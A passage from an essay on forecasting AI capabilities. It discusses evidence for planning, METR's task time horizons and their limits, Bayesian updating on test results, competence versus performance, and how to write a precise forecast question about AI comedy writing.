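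This is the kind of evidence needed under Borsboom's causal account, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the result change. It supports the claim that the model planned in a narrow sense, by selecting a goal and then choosing words that led to it. The model also represented more than one possible ending, which is a small step toward searching among alternatives. But nothing shows that it compared whole lines before choosing, and it planned only one line ahead.

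### METR's time horizons

The nonprofit METR measures something much closer to completing a long project. Its chart of "time horizons" is one of the most influential in AI forecasting. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model is expected to complete half the time. Task length here means how long a human expert takes, not how long the model takes.

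The method has three steps:

1. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task while someone times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For example, if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as √(1 × 4), or two hours.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and a program usually decides whether it succeeded.
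3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is higher for better models, and β is how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). If t is in minutes, α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2⁷ minutes, or just over two hours. The same model's 80% horizon would be 26 minutes.

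A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown very fast, from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by February 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the Claude estimate is wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*). In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On November 20, it published an update with longer tasks, whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant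 model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

### How much to trust the hours

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours, and the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%.

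The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on estimates. Its averages also leave out people who failed, who might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. METR also suspects an error that makes the times too long, since the people it hires are new to each project and probably work more slowly than someone who knows it well. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations.

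Even when the doubling time is steady, each doubling can represent a different gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of 228 tasks is for AI and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Longer tasks are generally harder for AI, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, length makes almost no difference to difficulty. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether tasks that take a month will follow the pattern of the shorter ones.

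The tasks are also unusually clean. METR makes them self-contained and tells the model exactly what counts as success, whereas real projects depend on colleagues, past conversations and unwritten goals. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. The November update included some open-ended tasks, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

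Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, he finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because he estimated the horizons from scores on Epoch's index, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But METR's own results would lead us to expect a gap in that direction.

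Even a perfect measure of task length would not measure planning. METR does exclude some tasks that are long without being complicated. For example, it counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem, so a person doing it has to keep revising the plan.

An AI system may not have to revise its plan on a task where a person would. METR notes that models often write in one go the code that people build up through repeated attempts. A task that takes an engineer eight hours of false starts may then require no revision from the model, and the score doesn't show whether the model revised its plan. Testers could find out by breaking something the model depends on, such as a piece of software, halfway through the task without telling it. If the model notices and finds a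 way around the problem, it has revised its plan.

### Four answers to "Can AI plan?"

AI can produce correct sequences of actions. The competition problems are strong evidence of this because they were new, a program checked the answers, and disguising the names reduced the best model's performance only slightly.

The evidence for search is weaker. Claude 3.5 Haiku had several rhymes available before it wrote its line, and Gemini solved some puzzles that one careless move would ruin. But the Blocksworld recipe and the failed river crossing show that a model can do well on some planning problems without being good at search. A forecaster interested in search should ask whether a model can find the shortest plan in unfamiliar domains, on problems too large to solve by a lucky guess.

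These tests measure revision least well. PlanBench gives the model a description of what has changed, and METR's scores don't distinguish between models that recover from mistakes and models that don't make any.

METR's results show that AI can complete some long software projects when success is easy to check. They are much weaker evidence that AI can plan a wedding, where the florist may cancel and no program can check whether the couple is happy. More elicitation might help a model deal with a cancellation, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a successful wedding.

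## How far a result should move a forecast

If an AI system organizes a wedding next June, people who doubted that AI could plan will have to decide how far to change their minds. That depends on how likely a system with the ability was to succeed, and how likely a system without it was to succeed anyway. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, uses it to update the odds:

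odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ana gives a 30% chance that a certain system can write comedy as well as a professional, so her odds are 3 to 7. (The probabilities about comedy here and below are only illustrations.) She thinks a system with the ability would pass her test of one-liners 95% of the time, and a system without it 40% of the time. A pass multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, .95/.40 or about 2.4, which raises her probability from 30% to about 50%.

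If developers have trained their systems on thousands of rated one-liners, a system that can't write anything longer might pass 80% of the time. The ratio is then about 1.2, and the same pass raises her probability only to .34.

If a system fails the test, Ana compares how often systems with and without the ability would fail it. If systems with the ability fail 5% of the time and systems without it fail 60% of the time, a failure cuts her probability from .30 to about .03. But a clumsy prompt might make even systems with the ability fail half the time. A failure would then lower her probability only to .26.

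| Situation (illustrative numbers) | Able systems pass | Other systems pass | Ana's probability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training, good elicitation | .95 | .40 | .50 | .03 |
| Training toward the test | .95 | .80 | .34 | .10 |
| Poor elicitation | .50 | .40 | .35 | .26 |

Training toward the test and poor elicitation each make both a pass and a failure less informative. People usually mention training when a system passes and poor elicitation when it fails, but Ana should account for both before she sees the result.

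She can partly measure the pass rates. If working comedy writers take the test and a third of them fail, .95 is probably too high. If a crude joke generator that nobody finds funny passes half the time, .40 is too low. ELIZA served as this kind of check in the Turing test experiments. Neither the writers nor the generator is a perfect stand-in for a 2028 system, which may have been trained on a million audience votes.

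### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives two examples. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one on a support. They apparently expect things to fall and just have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak, because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

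Firestone recommends the same care with machines, and describes three ways to make a comparison fairer:

- **Limit the machine as nature limits people.** Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made programs view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool the programs made the cat look doglike to people too.
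- **Limit people as designers limit the machine.** Some programs labeled meaningless patterns as "crossword puzzle", which seemed bizarre. But the programs had to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from a few of the same labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each a suitable version of the task.** People can recognize an object from a small patch of a picture, until the patch shrinks past a certain size and they suddenly can't. Programs seemed to get worse only gradually, but they showed the same sudden drop when researchers used patches selected for programs.

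Some failures remain convincing after this scrutiny. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Those networks are now out of date, but the conclusion about them was sound because the task was simple and the two possible answers were the same for everyone.

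Language models have had unfair tests too. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The examples may have taught the models the skill, but the people had practiced as well, so the second comparison was still fairer.

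A more serious objection is that if a bad prompt could explain every failure, no failure would ever count against a model. The case of Nim suggests that whoever offers an excuse for a failure should say what would remove it, and someone should then try that. Each time a plausible remedy doesn't help, the failure becomes stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. It never becomes proof, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the absence of an ability is particularly hard to establish because the result depends partly on the user's skill.

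People also disagree about which of a test's demands are part of the ability. Language models matched or beat average people on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but did worse when the puzzle used a scrambled alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Other researchers replied that the scrambled version requires counting letters, which those models did badly without a programming tool. Giving the models such a tool would show whether counting caused the drop, but not whether reasoning by analogy, as the critics understand it, includes counting.

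Human errors need to be judged by the same standard as a model's. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to dismiss people's mistakes as slips while treating a model's as incompetence. A test can avoid this double standard by excusing some of the model's errors or by counting people's errors too. Counting people's errors is easier in a comedy test, because raters can score the professionals' bad jokes along with the model's.

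### When a model can do something

These disputes would be easier to settle with a definition of what it means for a model to have an ability. Philosophers have long suggested that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. With some changes, this idea also works for AI models. A model has an ability if there are conditions, such as a certain prompt and set of tools, under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task.

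"Attempt" can refer to a pattern in behavior, without implying that the model wants anything. The pattern is that the model's answer depends on the details that matter and not on the others. Researchers could check for it in the seating puzzles by changing a clue or renaming the guests.

The condition about attempts excludes both memorized answers and refusals. A model that recites a memorized answer doesn't respond to a changed clue, so its success isn't evidence of the ability. When a system refuses a comedy prompt to avoid giving offense, the refusal isn't a failed attempt at being funny.

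This account has weaknesses too:

- If a developer trains a system so thoroughly that no prompt can get an offensive joke out of it, the definition might still credit the system with the ability, because it would succeed if it tried. One repair is to require that the system can be brought to make the attempt.
- If a system attempts only ten of 200 prompts, ten successes are thin evidence of reliability.
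- The test for an attempt works better for puzzles than for jokes. Even a small change in wording can reasonably lead to a different joke, so it is hard to say which details don't matter.
- "Some conditions" may include a harness that took a year to build. Such a system may have the ability in principle and still be useless to a television producer.

A forecaster can avoid the last problem by naming the conditions in the question. For example, "Can AI write a sitcom?" becomes "Can a public model write a sitcom within a given budget and with a given amount of human help?"

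### What a demonstration shows

One success proves that a system can succeed under the conditions of that attempt, but it is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed. A system that writes a good script only 5% of the time could still write one on its first attempt. To rule out success rates below 90% with the usual 95% confidence, a system would have to succeed 29 times in a row.

A single failure is also weak evidence. It may come from an unlucky output, an ambiguous question or a grading program that misread the answer (*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, 2026).

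Hidden attempts can make a success almost useless as evidence. Suppose a system with professional ability writes a great script in half of its attempts, and a system without it does so in 5%. If a company announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 10, and Ana's probability rises from .30 to .81. If the company instead makes 50 attempts and shows only the best, a system without the ability has a 92% chance of producing at least one great script. The ratio drops to about 1.08, so the same script should raise Ana's probability only to .32.

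The Pokémon games show what else a forecaster needs to know. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence. Someone who wants to know what such results show about AI's ability to learn a game should ask about five things:

1. **Attempts.** How many runs did people start, with this model and others, and how many got stuck?
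2. **Selection.** Did someone choose the run before or after seeing how it ended? An organizer who announces a run in advance can't quietly drop it.
3. **Human help.** Did anyone restart the game, rewrite the instructions or add a hint when the model got lost?
4. **Harness.** A simple harness might just send the model pictures of the screen and pass on its button presses. A more elaborate one could read the player's position from the game's memory, draw a map and calculate routes. With the second harness, getting through a cave would show little about the model's ability to find its way.
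5. **Cost.** How much time, money and computing did the run take?

The Pokémon forecast excluded wins that relied on special training for the game or on a harness that gave more help than the one in the Claude Plays Pokémon project. Without the limit on the harness, a win might have been mainly the harness builder's achievement. The same doubt applies to Astra's perfect ARC-AGI-3 score, which it got with an adapted harness.

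A model that needs months of play can seem less slow next to a child if the two are compared by computing instead of time. Planned Obsolescence argues that computing is the fairer measure, and roughly estimates that a child's brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a leading model uses 4 × 10¹¹ for each token it processes. On those figures, a model could process about 450 million tokens before it used as much computing as a child who played for 50 hours.

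### Forecasting through an indicator

Before a test takes place, a forecaster has to allow for both results. Let A mean that the system has the ability, and I that it passes the indicator. P(A|I) is the probability of A if I happens. Then:

P(A) = P(A|I) × P(I) + P(A|not I) × P(not I)

Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that some 2028 system will pass her test of one-liners. She gives a 50% chance that the system can write comedy as well as a professional if it passes, and a 10% chance if it fails. Her forecast for the ability is therefore .5 × .8 + .1 × .2, or 42%. Anyone who reads her 80% as the forecast for the ability nearly doubles her actual estimate.

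By the same formula, a pass would raise her estimate by only eight points, from .42 to .50, because she already expects one. A failure would lower it by 32 points.

The forecaster can go wrong if she responds to news about the indicator by changing only one number. Suppose ratings of AI one-liners jump in 2027, and she raises the chance of a pass to .95. If she changes nothing else, her forecast for the ability rises from .42 to .48. But if the jump came entirely from practice on rated one-liners, the forecast should stay at .42, so she also has to lower her estimate of the chance of the ability given a pass, from .50 to about .44.

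### Why two tests may count as little more than one

A second test helps most when its errors differ from those of the first. Ana's prior was .30, and 95% of able systems and 40% of other systems pass the first test. If a second test has the same pass rates and unrelated errors, passing both raises her probability to .71. But the errors may be related, for example because developers trained on both tests or the same AI judge scored both. If 80% of the systems that pass the first test without the ability also pass the second, passing both raises her probability to only .55, compared with .50 after one test.

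Two good tests of humor should correlate, because funny systems will tend to pass both. The second test is less valuable when the same unfunny systems also tend to pass both.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute measured how informative forecasting questions are. They interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecast questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much each result would change their forecast of extinction.

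The measure of a question's value is the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove. Uncertainty about something with probability p is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is 1 when p is .5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Ana's uncertainty about the ability is H(.42), or .98. After the test of one-liners, her uncertainty will be H(.5) with probability .8 and H(.1) with probability .2, which averages .89. The test therefore removes about 9% of her uncertainty on average.

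Suppose she also gives a 30% chance that producers will want to film the system's scripts, and a 90% chance that it has the ability if they do. To keep her overall forecast at 42%, she must give about a 21% chance that it has the ability if they don't. The script test removes about 32% of her uncertainty, even though she expects the system to fail it. If she also assumes that any system that passes with scripts will pass with one-liners, the two tests together remove about 34%, less than the 41% she would get by adding their separate reductions of 9% and 32%.

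McCaslin and colleagues found that learning the answer to their best question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and a weak response to them, would remove 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction. Learning the outcome of a well-known bet on when a machine will pass a Turing test would remove 0.27%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

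The ranking comes from only eight people, and some of their estimates were snap judgments. It measures how far they expected to change their minds, which may differ from how far they will. It also applies only to forecasts of extinction, and the Turing test bet may still be quite informative about whether machines can pass for people.

Even good questions may settle little of a deep disagreement. In another project from the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer. By their own estimates, one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap. The researchers also didn't know how the questions correlated, so nobody could add up the effects of several questions. *Conditional Trees* describes a partial remedy, which is to ask forecasters about every combination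 of results. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations, but Ana has only two questions.

### The comedy forecast, rewritten

The original forecast was "AI will be as funny as a professional comedy writer by the end of 2028." A replacement has to specify which professionals. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, warns that claims that AI beats people often depend on a weak human standard. In one study, raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors' answers, but the doctors were replying to strangers on Reddit.

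Ana and Ben could agree on this version: "By December 31, 2028, an AI system will write new one-liners and half-hour scripts that American audiences and producers like about as much as those of professional television writers." The details, which are again only illustrations, would be these:

- **Comparison group.** Twelve people with at least two seasons of paid work on the staff of a television comedy take part. They receive their usual pay, and a bonus if they beat the system.
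- **One-liners.** Both sides get the same topics from that week's news, write 200 lines and choose their own best fifty. A thousand adults rate the lines on a five-point scale without knowing who wrote them. The system passes if the results rule out, with 95% confidence, that its average is more than 0.2 points below the writers'.
- **Scripts.** Each side writes six scripts from the same premises. Nine producers read all twelve without knowing who wrote them, and each picks six to film. The system passes if its scripts get at least 22 of the 54 picks.
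- **The system.** The organizers choose one public system before the test, so that nobody can enter twenty and report the luckiest. Its developer gets practice topics, a budget of $20,000 and a month to build a harness, then can't change anything. No person edits or selects the system's work.
- **Judges.** A comedy editor, a psychologist who designs tests and an AI researcher rule on disputes and publish their reasons. The question names them from the start, and they may not forecast on it or work for an AI developer.
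- **Safeguards.** The judges search for recycled jokes, compare ratings for lines of similar length, and report refusals separately. Several weaker systems take both tests, to show how often a system passes without much ability. If nobody runs the tests in time, the question is void, not false.

The script test lets a system pass with fewer than half the picks because a system exactly as good as the writers would score below half about as often as above it. Strictly requiring systems to match the writers would fail many capable ones.

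The question resolves as true only if the system passes both tests. Ana can separately forecast whether the system is as funny as a professional:

| Result | Chance of this result | Chance the system is as funny as a professional, given this result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both tests | .30 | .90 | .27 |
| Passes only with one-liners | .50 | .26 | .13 |
| Passes neither | .20 | .10 | .02 |
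| Total | 1.00 | | .42 |

If the system passes both tests, she leaves a 10% chance that it lacks the ability, because six scripts aren't a season of television, producers can be wrong about what audiences will enjoy, and nobody has tested the system in front of a live crowd or outside the United States. If it passes neither, she leaves a 10% chance that it has the ability, mostly because it might have passed with a better harness.

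Ben can accept every number in the table except the .26 in the middle row, because he thinks a system that can write only one-liners is almost certainly not as funny as a professional. If he changes it to .06, his total is .32, ten points below Ana's.
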